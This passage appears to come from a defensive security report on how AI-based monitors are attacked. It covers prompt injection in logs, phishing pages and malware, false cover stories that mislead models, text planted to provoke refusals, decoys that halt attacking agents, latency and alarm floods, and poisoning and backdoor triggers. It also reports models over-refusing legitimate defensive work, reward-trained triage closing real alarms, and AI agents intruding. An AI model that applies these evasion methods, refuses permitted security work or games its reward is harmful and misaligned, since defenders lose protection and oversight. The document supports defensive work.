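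Pandey and Bhujang report that the strongest defence cut the attacks' average success rate, over all tasks and kinds of text, from 26.6% to 11.8%. This average understates the remaining risk because half of the attacks almost never worked even without defences. An attacker would choose one of the two kinds that did work, and for those the average fell from about a half to about a quarter.

However, these rates are per log entry, and an intrusion usually leaves more than one. If an intruder left five entries, each with an independent one-in-three chance of passing as harmless, all five would pass only about once in 250 times. But the verdicts probably aren't independent, because the intruder would plant the same text in all five entries.

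The study covers one model and artificial logs, and its attacker cannot learn from earlier attempts. Such results can also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection, and it predicted that blunt commands would get 92% of attacks labelled harmless, but the actual figure was zero.

### Phishing pages

Attackers have more ways to hide instructions from people in phishing pages, because they control the whole page and can include text that a model reads but visitors don't see. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and planted 25 different messages in each of eight places, which made 2,000 pages. Four models had to decide whether each page was phishing from its source code, a screenshot and the web address. Without the planted messages, every model recognised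 all ten pages as phishing in every trial. This was an easy test, because the brands were famous and the domain names were random letters.

The researchers compared a plain prompt, a more detailed prompt from earlier research, and a set of layered defences. The layered version encloses the page in markers that an attacker can't predict and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence. It also looks up which domain names belong to the brand and adds them to the prompt. Ordinary code then checks that the answer has the right format.

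They then repeated the test with 25 real phishing sites, trying nine combinations of message type and location on each. They also measured false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-visited websites.

| Model | 2,000 test pages: plain prompt | 2,000 test pages: layered | Real phishing sites: plain prompt | Real phishing sites: layered | False alarms: plain prompt | False alarms: layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
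| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The first four columns of figures show how often the attack succeeded. The researchers counted any answer other than "phishing" as a success, including refusals and malformed output, some of which came from text designed to cause them. The figures therefore overstate how often a model called a phishing page harmless. This distinction matters for an automated system only if the system responds sensibly when it gets no usable answer.

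GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate in the table, at 0.3%, or 5 failures in 2,000. With the same defences, it failed on 8.9% of pages from real phishing sites, about 20 of 225. The real-site test used fewer types of message, but that can't explain much of the thirtyfold gap, because GPT-5 failed only five times across all the test pages. It would be a mistake to plan around the 0.3% figure, because a bank's customers will meet real pages, which are messier than templates.

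How well the defences work also depends heavily on the underlying model. Llama 4 Maverick still failed on most of the test pages with every layer of defence in place. Gemma 3 improved considerably but wrongly flagged a quarter of the legitimate websites, up from 6.5%. No bank could act on those alarms automatically. Even GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 1.2% (three sites out of 250) would mean 12,000 false alarms per million legitimate pages, though an estimate from so small a sample is uncertain.

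A longer prompt on its own did not reliably reduce failures. The detailed instructions cut GPT-5's failure rate on the test pages to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's to 76.2%. The most effective messages overall claimed that the page had a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or research. With the plain prompt, these claims succeeded on 58.3% of pages with GPT-5 and 97.3% with Grok. Like the false authority that worked on the logs, they give the model a reason to reach the wrong verdict.

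### An injection that failed

Criminals have tried this too. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished piece of malware to VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text inside it that told any AI model reading the code to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the company's own AI-based analysis system classed the file as malicious and cited the attempted injection as part of the evidence.

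Check Point believes that this was the first documented case of its kind. It is good evidence that malware authors have thought of the technique, but only weak evidence that it doesn't work, because the text was a blunt command. Such commands also failed every time in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, and Check Point Research thought this one was poorly written even for a blunt command. There is also a selection effect, because researchers are more likely to find and publish commands like this than believable false explanations. A command addressed to an AI model stands out to anyone who reads the file, whereas a believable false explanation looks like an ordinary comment or description.

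### Newer models and false explanations

GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 are old models by late 2026, and newer ones might resist hidden instructions better. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Gemini 4, a frontier model that Google announced in September 2026, on monitoring a simulated large technology company with 35 log sources. Other detectors raised the alarms, and the model read each alarm with the events behind it and could close any it judged harmless. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data.

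Fixed commands planted in the logs did not cause Gemini 4 to close any alarms, but they caused a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close one.

Canale then tried an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack according to how the defence responds. A second language model wrote text for the fields that an attacker legitimately controls, checked whether the monitor had closed the alarm, and tried again. The texts that worked gave plausible but false explanations of why the activity was routine, instead of giving commands.

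Without hidden instructions, flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases in this test. The attacker's hidden instructions got it to close 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without hidden instructions, and the attacker got it to close 17% of the rest on the first attempt and no more within four attempts. A fixed rule let the model close an alarm only when it was very confident and the other detectors had not rated the risk as high. It cut the attacker's success rates to 30% for flash-lite and 8% for Gemini 4.

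The newer model resisted much better, though the percentages for Gemini 4 are based on 24 cases, so 17% means four cases. The attacker roughly doubled the number of attacks that the model already missed through its own mistakes. The study is a single-author preprint that uses simulated data, and its attacker has the unusual advantage of seeing every verdict. An intruder inside a bank's network rarely learns that an analyst has stopped receiving alerts. Someone who runs a phishing site is better placed because they can check whether browsers have started to block it.

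The same gap between models appears in malware analysis. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIBI* that a misleading story inside the file changed 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 malicious verdicts to benign, but produced no benign verdicts from GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. Telling Gemini to distrust such claims roughly halved the number of changed verdicts.

False claims don't always change the verdict, even in ordinary models. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments planted in program code said that the code had already been audited. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. One possible reason is that a model reviewing code can check the claim against the code itself. But if a log entry shows an administrator's tool running at night, with a note that the work is authorised, the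 monitor can't check the note from the entry alone. It would need the maintenance schedule or another record that the attacker can't write to.

### Marking, filtering and fixed answers

Marking untrusted text shows the model where the text came from without removing any of it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that a marking technique called spotlighting cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to below 2% in its inventors' tests. The inventors warned that an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, so Koide and colleagues used unpredictable markers.

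Marking is meant to make the model treat the enclosed text as evidence rather than as commands, but a false cover story can still mislead a model that treats it as evidence. When Canale's attacker succeeded, the model may have followed its instructions perfectly, weighed the false explanation along with everything else, and believed it. If so, better separation of instructions from data would not have helped. This weakens the comparison with SQL injection, because even a model that separated the two perfectly could be lied to, as a human analyst can.

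A filter removes suspicious text before the model reads it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, adding a keyword filter to the marked fields cut corrupted summaries from 75% to 27%, a larger drop than from marking alone on that task. The filter had no measurable effect against false claims of authority in the labelling task. David C doubts filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

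More sophisticated detectors also tend to look for commands. One, called DataSentinel, gives a model a small task together with the suspect text and flags the text if it diverts the model from the task. A false claim that contains no commands does not divert the model, so DataSentinel does not flag it.

Filters also create a problem for a security monitor, because the text they remove is part of the evidence. A monitor that discards a suspicious log entry loses the record of the attack, and an intruder could cause this by deliberately putting suspicious text in the entry. It is safer to treat a filter match as an alarm, much as Check Point's system did with the malware. This produces more false alarms, for instance from a security company's newsletter that discusses prompt injection.

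Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers stops planted text from producing a rambling or malformed reply that breaks the next program, and it prevents a summary from repeating the attacker's words. But a wrong "benign" is still an allowed answer. This is consistent with Pandey and Bhujang's figures, in which corrupted summaries fell by half with fixed answers compared with marking alone, while wrong labels rose.

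### Training a model to resist

The remaining option is to change the model through adversarial training, as builders of numerical detectors do. Developers train the model on injections that have succeeded against it, so that it learns to continue its task when it encounters them. Writing thousands of injections by hand is slow, so developers use a second model to generate them, reward it whenever one succeeds, and keep every success as a training example. It seems natural to expect that a tool that finds more successful attacks will produce a better-defended model.

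He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that it may not. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models acting as agents that carry out office tasks, not as monitors. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of each model on each collection, then attacked the copies in three new ways, two of which kept rewriting the injection for about 250 attempts. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

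| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's collection | Trained on PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on correct examples | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on correct examples | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, and Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* leads with this result. However, only the first row shows a large difference. The other rows differ by one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections). Help Net Security also notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded there on the unprotected Qwen model. It is fair to conclude that a larger collection does not reliably help, but the evidence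 that it does harm comes mostly from one comparison.

The explanation from He and colleagues is plausible. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by rewording that trick for task after task. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model being trained then sees thousands of versions of a few tricks. When the researchers gave the attack tool an extra reward for new tricks and also changed the training method, the rewriting attacks hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. Because the researchers made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety.

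Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at its job. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after learning from correct examples. The researchers think that such models learn to stop working whenever the data contains anything that sounds like an order. A security monitor with this habit would stall on many ordinary emails and support tickets, because they often contain instructions from one person to another.

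Some direct evidence on monitors comes from training meant to improve verdicts in general, not to address injections. Canale trained a 4-billion-parameter model to sort alarms, first on correct examples and then by reward. He left ten types of attack out of the training and tested the model on them. After one pass through the correct examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alarms for these attacks. He then ran the reward training six times, and each run raised that share, to between 43% and 86%.

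His explanation is in the rewards. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for passing it to a person. For a real attack it lost 1 point by closing the alarm and earned 0.5 by passing it on. If the alarm has probability p of being a real attack, the average rewards are:

- closing it: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- passing it on: 0.5p

Closing earns more when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, or when p is below 0.4. A model that learned this rule would close an alarm it rated 39% likely to be a real attack, which no SOC would want. Canale presents this as a hypothesis, because the model reported the same confidence in every answer and he could not check what it had learned. Multiplying the penalty for closing a real attack by five gave mixed results. A second pass through the correct examples, without reward training, reduced wrongful closures to 13%.

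## Making the monitor give no answer

A language model checking a malicious file may label it hostile, label it harmless, or return no usable answer. If the surrounding program blocks only files labeled hostile, either of the last two results lets the file through. Koide and colleagues therefore counted refusals and malformed answers as successful attacks on their phishing detectors.

A monitor fails open if the system lets events through when the monitor gives no verdict, and fails closed if the system holds them back. To exploit a monitor that fails open, an attacker can provoke a safety refusal, garble the model's output or make it run out of time. An attacker can also let the monitor keep giving verdicts but set off more alarms than the people who act on them can handle.

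### Malware that provokes a refusal

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. Providers often add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs and can replace an answer with a refusal.

In June 2026, security companies found malware carrying text meant to set off such refusals. The malware was part of Shai-Hulud, a campaign that spreads through npm and PyPI, the public collections of JavaScript and Python code, and steals passwords and access keys from the computers of people who install an infected package. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 affected package files, though not all of them carried the text. In the PyPI packages that did, the text was a long comment at the top of the main malicious file. The computer skips the comment when running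 the program, but a language model checking the file reads it.

Accounts of the text differ. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) cites an analysis that found an instruction to report the package as clean. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a report for the software company JFrog, found no request for a favourable verdict in his sample, only material that would make a model stop. Cohen's sample came from npm and Zscaler's from PyPI, so both may be right. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) had already described how planted text could make a model refuse chosen questions when it looks up documents before answering.

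Cohen gave his file to several models in the ways people normally use them: in a chatbot, through a programming interface (API), inside a coding agent and on a local computer. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

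As the blocked models' answers appeared, Cohen could see that they identified the disguised code and even the planted text. The guardrail then replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal.

He concludes that the guardrail, not the model's ability, explains the different results. The results fit this, but he tested only one file and doesn't say how many times he repeated the test. Providers also adjust their guardrails, so the list of models that passed may already be out of date. The contrast between Gemini's two results will probably remain a useful warning for longer, because a bank could have tried the file in the chatbot, seen a correct analysis, and then got a refusal when it connected its monitor through the API.

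The text had no effect on conventional checks, which have no safety training or guardrails for it to trigger. Cohen lists several warning signs that anyone could have found without a language model, including a script that runs on installation in a package that should contain only descriptions of data types. Socket adds that pattern-matching and behavioural rules still work.

### Refusals that nobody planned

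Language models also refuse some ordinary security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student defenders made to three models during a US cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests. They refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none of those for log analysis. These figures count vague, evasive answers as refusals. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

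Log analysis did cause refusals in July 2026, when the AI platform Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by autonomous AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the company's requests because the requests contained large numbers of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The students' questions about logs probably contained far fewer real attack commands.

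Refusals may therefore be most common when the evidence shows a real attack. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, where 10 of a million daily events are hostile, uses a model that refuses to assess 3 of those 10 and one in 10,000 of the harmless events. It gets about 103 refusals a day, 3 of them for attacks. A refused event is nearly 3,000 times as likely to be hostile as an average event. That justifies reviewing refused events, but blocking them automatically would mostly affect honest customers.

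The program that calls the model may not recognise a refusal. In experiments with AI agents, Bau Lab (2026) found that a provider's content restrictions appeared as truncated "unknown error" messages. An engineer who saw one would probably look for a network fault.

### Decoys that stop attacking agents

Defenders have tried the same trick on attackers. The security company Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alert when an intruder reads them. But an alert leaves little time to respond. In an earlier Tracebit experiment described in *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), the top models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes. Tracebit therefore hid text in a decoy to make an attacking agent's model refuse to continue.

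Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs with five models in a cloud account of about 300 resources. The researchers had deliberately left the account open to ten kinds of attack, and each agent started with a low-privileged login.

| Result of the run | No decoy | One decoy with refusal text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
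| At least one attack completed | 91% | 15% |

The experiment is also relevant to a bank's monitor, because each agent had usually read tens of thousands of tokens before it reached the decoy. Most texts that cause a refusal on their own did not cause one after that much other text, but some still did. One planted entry in a long log could stop a monitor in the same way.

The percentages probably overstate how well the method would work against real intruders. Tracebit told the agents to explore the whole account, which made them likely to find the decoy, and it had chosen the texts by testing many on agents beforehand. The runs without refusal text also had no decoy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. However, an ordinary fake password seems unlikely to stop an agent.

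The samples for individual models are also small. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of gaining administrator access fell from 93% of runs to zero, but if the runs were split evenly among the models, each model had only about 15 per condition. Zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of almost 20%.

Tracebit did not test OpenAI's models or models stripped of their safeguards. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* notes that nobody knows yet how effective models without safeguards are at attacking, or whether the texts affect them. A criminal who learns of the decoys has an obvious reason to use a model without safeguards.

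### Answers that arrive garbled or late

A model can also reach the right conclusion but fail to deliver it in a usable form. Koide and colleagues saw answers in which the explanation mentioned signs of phishing but the part meant for the next program was corrupted.

When the model gives no usable answer, ordinary code determines what happens next. Suppose the program expects a field called "hostile" containing true or false. In several common programming languages, a missing field can come back as an empty value, and a simple test treats an empty value as false. The monitor then fails open, although nobody designed it to. To prevent this, the program can check every reply against a fixed format and send any that fail to a fallback.

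An attacker can also slow a monitor down until its answer comes too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a model do far more work than usual on a single input. The input can be of ordinary size, so limits on the number or size of requests don't catch it, and the model's verdict may still be correct. Language models are especially vulnerable because the input influences how many tokens they produce. One seemingly innocent prompt reportedly triggered tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. A fraud scorer that does the same calculations for every payment is much less vulnerable.

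Slow items also delay everything behind them. Suppose a monitor handles ten emails at once and spends 15 seconds on each, so it processes 40 a minute. If an attacker sends one email in 20, and each of those takes 300 seconds, the average rises to about 29 seconds and capacity falls to about 20 a minute. A limit of 60 seconds per email brings capacity back up to about 35 a minute, but the attacker's emails then get no verdict.

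Gu and colleagues argue that the slowdown alone is a poor measure of the harm, which also depends on how much spare time the system has, whether queues build up and what happens to late results. They also distinguish limits on the work that enters a computationally heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. Capping the length of the final verdict doesn't help much if the model has already spent five minutes reasoning.

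### Too many alarms to read

A flood of alarms can keep analysts from reaching the one that matters, even if the monitor judges every event correctly. The bank in the earlier example has about 1,000 alarms a day, ten of them real. Suppose its analysts can examine them all. If an intruder sets off another 9,000 with crude decoy attacks, they can examine only a tenth of the total. If they choose at random, they will see about one of the ten alarms that matter, even though the monitor's miss rate hasn't changed. A language model that sorts the alarms would help, but it would have ten times as much to read, which brings back the problem of time.

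There is little evidence that attackers do this on purpose. Hugging Face found that the intruder had used decoys but doesn't attribute any delay to them. The intruder moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that at least part of the problem had been getting someone's attention. Grouping alarms by source makes a flood easier to handle, but it helps less against an intruder like this one, who worked from many short-lived computing environments.

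### When to let an event through

Zscaler ThreatLabz and Cohen both advise companies never to treat a refusal as a pass. This is easy to follow for a downloaded package, because a programmer can usually wait, but a shopper at a till and some equipment on a power grid can't.

For payments, the choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Let q be the probability that an event without a verdict is hostile, L the loss if a hostile event goes through, and C the cost of holding a harmless one. Letting the event through costs qL on average, and holding it costs (1 − q)C. Holding is cheaper when:

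q > C ÷ (L + C)

Suppose that wrongly turning away a customer making a €40 card payment costs the bank €5. Holding the payment makes sense only if more than 11% of card payments without a verdict are fraudulent. Now suppose that unnecessarily delaying a €2 million transfer costs €500. Holding the transfer makes sense if more than about one in 4,000 transfers without a verdict is fraudulent. With these figures, the card system should normally fail open and the transfer system should fail closed.

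An attacker can change q, however. Suppose ordinary faults leave 1,000 card payments a day without a score, nearly all of them legitimate. If a fraudster finds a way to cause timeouts and adds 200 fraudulent payments, 17% of the unscored payments are now fraudulent, and a rule that was sensible the day before loses money. The bank can limit the losses by capping the total value it approves without a score each hour and by raising an alarm when missing scores become more common.

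If the system fails closed, so that every missing verdict holds up a transfer, an attacker who can cause refusals or timeouts can stop the bank's transfers without stealing anything. The attacker can also flood the analysts who have to examine the held transfers.

The term "fail open" can be confusing on a power grid, because an open breaker stops the current but a monitor that fails open lets a command through. Holding a command is not always the safe choice. The system can hold an operator's routine command to open a breaker for maintenance until a second person confirms it. But when a protective relay detects a short circuit, the breaker has to open within a fraction of a second or equipment may burn, so the relay's command should never wait for an AI model.

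The table applies this reasoning to every result the monitor can return. A numerical fraud scorer can't refuse to answer, so the refusal entry for card payments applies only if a language model is used in the decision.

| What the monitor returns | €40 card payment | €2 million transfer | Routine remote command to open a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Approve if the card's fixed limits allow it | Continue to the usual second approval | Run the usual safety checks, then execute |
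| Hostile | Decline, or ask the customer to confirm in the bank's app | Hold and call the customer on a number already on file | Hold and verify with the operator who sent it |
| Refusal | Decide by fixed rules and log the refusal as a possible attack | Hold; a person reads the original record | Hold; a second operator confirms, and the SOC looks for planted text |
| Unreadable | Decide by fixed rules; never guess the verdict from fragments | Hold; retry once, then pass to a person | Hold; a second operator confirms by the manual procedure |
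| Timeout | Approve small amounts up to an hourly total, decline the rest | Hold; a person decides before the payment deadline | Hold; a second operator confirms by the manual procedure |

Retrying isn't much use after a refusal, because the text that caused the refusal is still there. After a timeout, it can make the problem worse, because the slow item takes up the monitor's time again.

### Exceptions for vetted defenders

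Providers can set a model to refuse less often for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. With such an arrangement, Hugging Face might not have had to switch models. The check has to happen outside the conversation, though, because telling the model about it can backfire. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defender's authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the mention was removed from the first group of requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

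Tracebit had such an exception, which let it use Opus 4.8 for cyberattack tests. In every run with the decoy, text on a different sensitive subject still kept the model from gaining administrator access. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the text in the June malware concerned nuclear and biological weapons, so an exception for cybersecurity might not have helped there either. The provider would have to loosen refusals on any subject an attacker might choose, including those where a harmful answer would do the most damage. It could reduce the danger by limiting the model to a one-word verdict for such accounts, since one word can't contain instructions for a weapon, but this would be of little use to an investigator who needs an explanation.

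Exceptions can also be narrow. Tracebit's exception covered Opus but not Anthropic's Fable models, whose guardrails prevented Tracebit from testing them at all. It also applied only to one program, Claude Code. A bank with similar terms could lose its exception by upgrading to a newer model. Attackers would also have a reason to steal an exempted account, and the intruder at Hugging Face did collect login credentials.

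Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own computers, which also keeps attack data and passwords in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the same advice and suggests testing commercial models on real malicious material before an incident. Who runs the model may matter as much as which model it is. When Tracebit used GLM 5.2 through an outside provider, the refusal text cut administrator takeovers from 64% to 6%. Running a model in-house removes the provider's filter but not the refusals trained into the model.

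A model that refuses less is not necessarily harder to mislead. In the phishing tests described earlier, planted text misled both open models more often than GPT-5. A bank that switches models to avoid refusals may get more false "harmless" verdicts, which are harder to notice than refusals because a program can count refusals.

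## Corrupting the monitor's training data and feedback

An attacker with enough time can corrupt the data or feedback from which the monitor's model learns, so that the model already has a weakness when the attack begins. This is called data poisoning. Unlike evasion, planted text and provoked refusals, it changes the model itself.

Attackers can poison a monitor's training data because the monitor has to keep learning as customers change their habits and equipment wears out. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites an industrial test site whose readings changed so much that a detector trained on the old data became useless. Operators therefore retrain on recent data, and anyone who can influence that data can influence the next version of the model.

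Attackers can usually corrupt a monitor's training data without breaking into the database that holds it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that defenders often collect malware samples from web repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers), where attackers can leave samples of their own. Similarly, some of a bank's customers are criminals, and they can add data to its payment history by making payments.

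### Raising the level a little each week

Suppose a monitor tracks how much data leaves a utility's office network each week and accepts any amount up to 20% above the previous week's. An intruder who wants to copy out a large archive raises the amount by 10% a week. The table compares this monitor with one that always measures against the original level of 100.

| Week | Level | Limit based on the previous week | Fixed limit |
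|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 121 | 132 | 120 (alarm) |
| 10 | 259 | 283 | 120 (alarm) |
| 20 | 673 | 734 | 120 (alarm) |

The first monitor never raises an alarm, even though the level reaches 6.7 times the original after 20 weeks. The fixed limit catches the intruder in week two, but it would also flag legitimate growth. If the company's ordinary traffic grew by 2% a week, it would pass the limit in week ten and set off an alarm every week after that.

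### A poisoned network detector

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this kind of attack on a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that connect cities. The traffic records came from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns in which traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. It subtracted those patterns from each new set of measurements and raised an alarm if the remainder was too large. This resembles the residual test on a power grid, except that PCA learns the expected pattern from past traffic.

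The attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the detector. In the week before the attack, he sent junk traffic along the route he planned to use, so that the model learned to treat large swings in traffic there as normal. He needed control of a router or some customers' machines at one of the network's entry points to do this.

Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker knew only the current traffic on his own link and raised average traffic along the route by 10%, the miss rate rose to 28%. An attacker who knew all the traffic on the network, including future traffic, raised it to 38%, but Rubinstein and colleagues included this case only to find the limits of the method. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that letting the model learn more patterns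 does not help.

The poisoned detector also raised fewer false alarms, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement. The junk traffic stays in the network's records, but someone would need a reason to look for it.

In the slow version, the attacker increased the traffic on the affected links by a fixed percentage each week, and the detector retrained weekly after discarding everything it had flagged. With growth of 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks, having discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic.

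The researchers tested the slow attack on simulated weeks of traffic because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. They argue that the steadier simulated traffic should have made detection easier, so the detector's failure on it is a serious flaw. But its inconsistency on real traffic also means that the detector was unreliable on that network before anyone attacked it.

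In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) replaced the standard calculation, in which extreme readings have a large effect, with one based on medians. For example, the mean of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 is 20, but the median is 10. They report that the resulting detector resisted the poisoning. A median works only while most of the readings are genuine, so it would not help against the intruder in the worked example, who raises the whole week's level and the median with it.

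Kravchik and colleagues similarly poisoned a neural network guarding a simulated chemical plant. Their attacker controlled a sensor, knew the detector's design, and sent false readings that gradually came to resemble the planned attack. Without poisoning, each of four attacks set off 73 to 349 alerts. After 4 to 11 sequences of false readings, three of the attacks set off none. The fourth set off 71 just before the plant shut down, too late to be of use.

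The attack was harder on the plant than on recorded data because the plant's controllers reacted to the false readings. Their reactions disturbed other sensors and could shut the plant down early. The researchers had to train two more models to predict these reactions, and a real attacker would need something equivalent without being able to experiment on the plant.

### False feedback

A fraud model also has to be trained on records of which past payments were fraudulent. Suppose a bank labels a payment as fraud if the cardholder disputes it, and as legitimate if nobody has disputed it after a few months. A criminal who controls both the card and the account receiving the money can make payments that resemble his planned fraud and never dispute them. He can also dispute honest purchases at one shop until the model rejects so many of the shop's customers that the bank loosens its rule for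 blocking payments. Both attacks require only ordinary accounts. Each account may look unremarkable by itself, but the bank's own records show groups of accounts with the same unusual mix of payments and disputes.

Feedback can mislead a model even when every label is correct. Suppose a security operations center receives 200 alarms of one type each month, of which 4 are real, and its monitor learns to hide any type of alarm that is real less than 1% of the time. An intruder sets off another 800 harmless alarms of that type. The analysts rightly close all 800, the share that are real falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the monitor starts hiding the alarm that would have exposed the intruder. The surge in alarms is visible in the logs, but analysts may see it as another reason to silence that type.

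A monitor that closes alarms by itself can corrupt its own feedback even if no attacker tampers with it. If it wrongly closes an alarm about a real attack and nobody checks, the case enters the training data labeled as harmless, and the next version is more likely to repeat the mistake.

Few published studies seem to measure feedback attacks on banks or security operations centers. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a related problem in a detector that many computers train together. One of those computers can submit records that make the detector rate a planned attack as less unusual on all of them. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that earlier researchers used poisoned human feedback to make language models give labels the attacker chose.

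### Triggers planted in language models

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a word, phrase or other feature whose presence in the input changes a model's behaviour. An attacker plants one by adding training examples that pair the feature with the unwanted behaviour. Those examples are the best evidence of the attack, but a bank that buys a finished model never sees them.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how many documents a poisoning attack takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

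Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the required percentage were constant, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. A model's large size therefore doesn't rule out an attack by someone who can publish a few hundred web pages.

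The trigger made these models produce garbled text rather than miss an attack, and Anthropic describes the triggers as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Garbled output from a security monitor would still matter if the system fails open, meaning that it lets an event through when the monitor fails. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

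They also tested fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task and the stage a bank is more likely to do itself. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

### From garbled text to missed attacks

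Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried to plant a blind spot in a model that sorts security alerts. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 of them benign, and then repeated the training with 100 more. The added alerts were all malicious, came from one fictional user, and were falsely labelled as benign.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: user's attacks missed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen3 4B: user's attacks missed |
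|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Correct labels | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| False labels added | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

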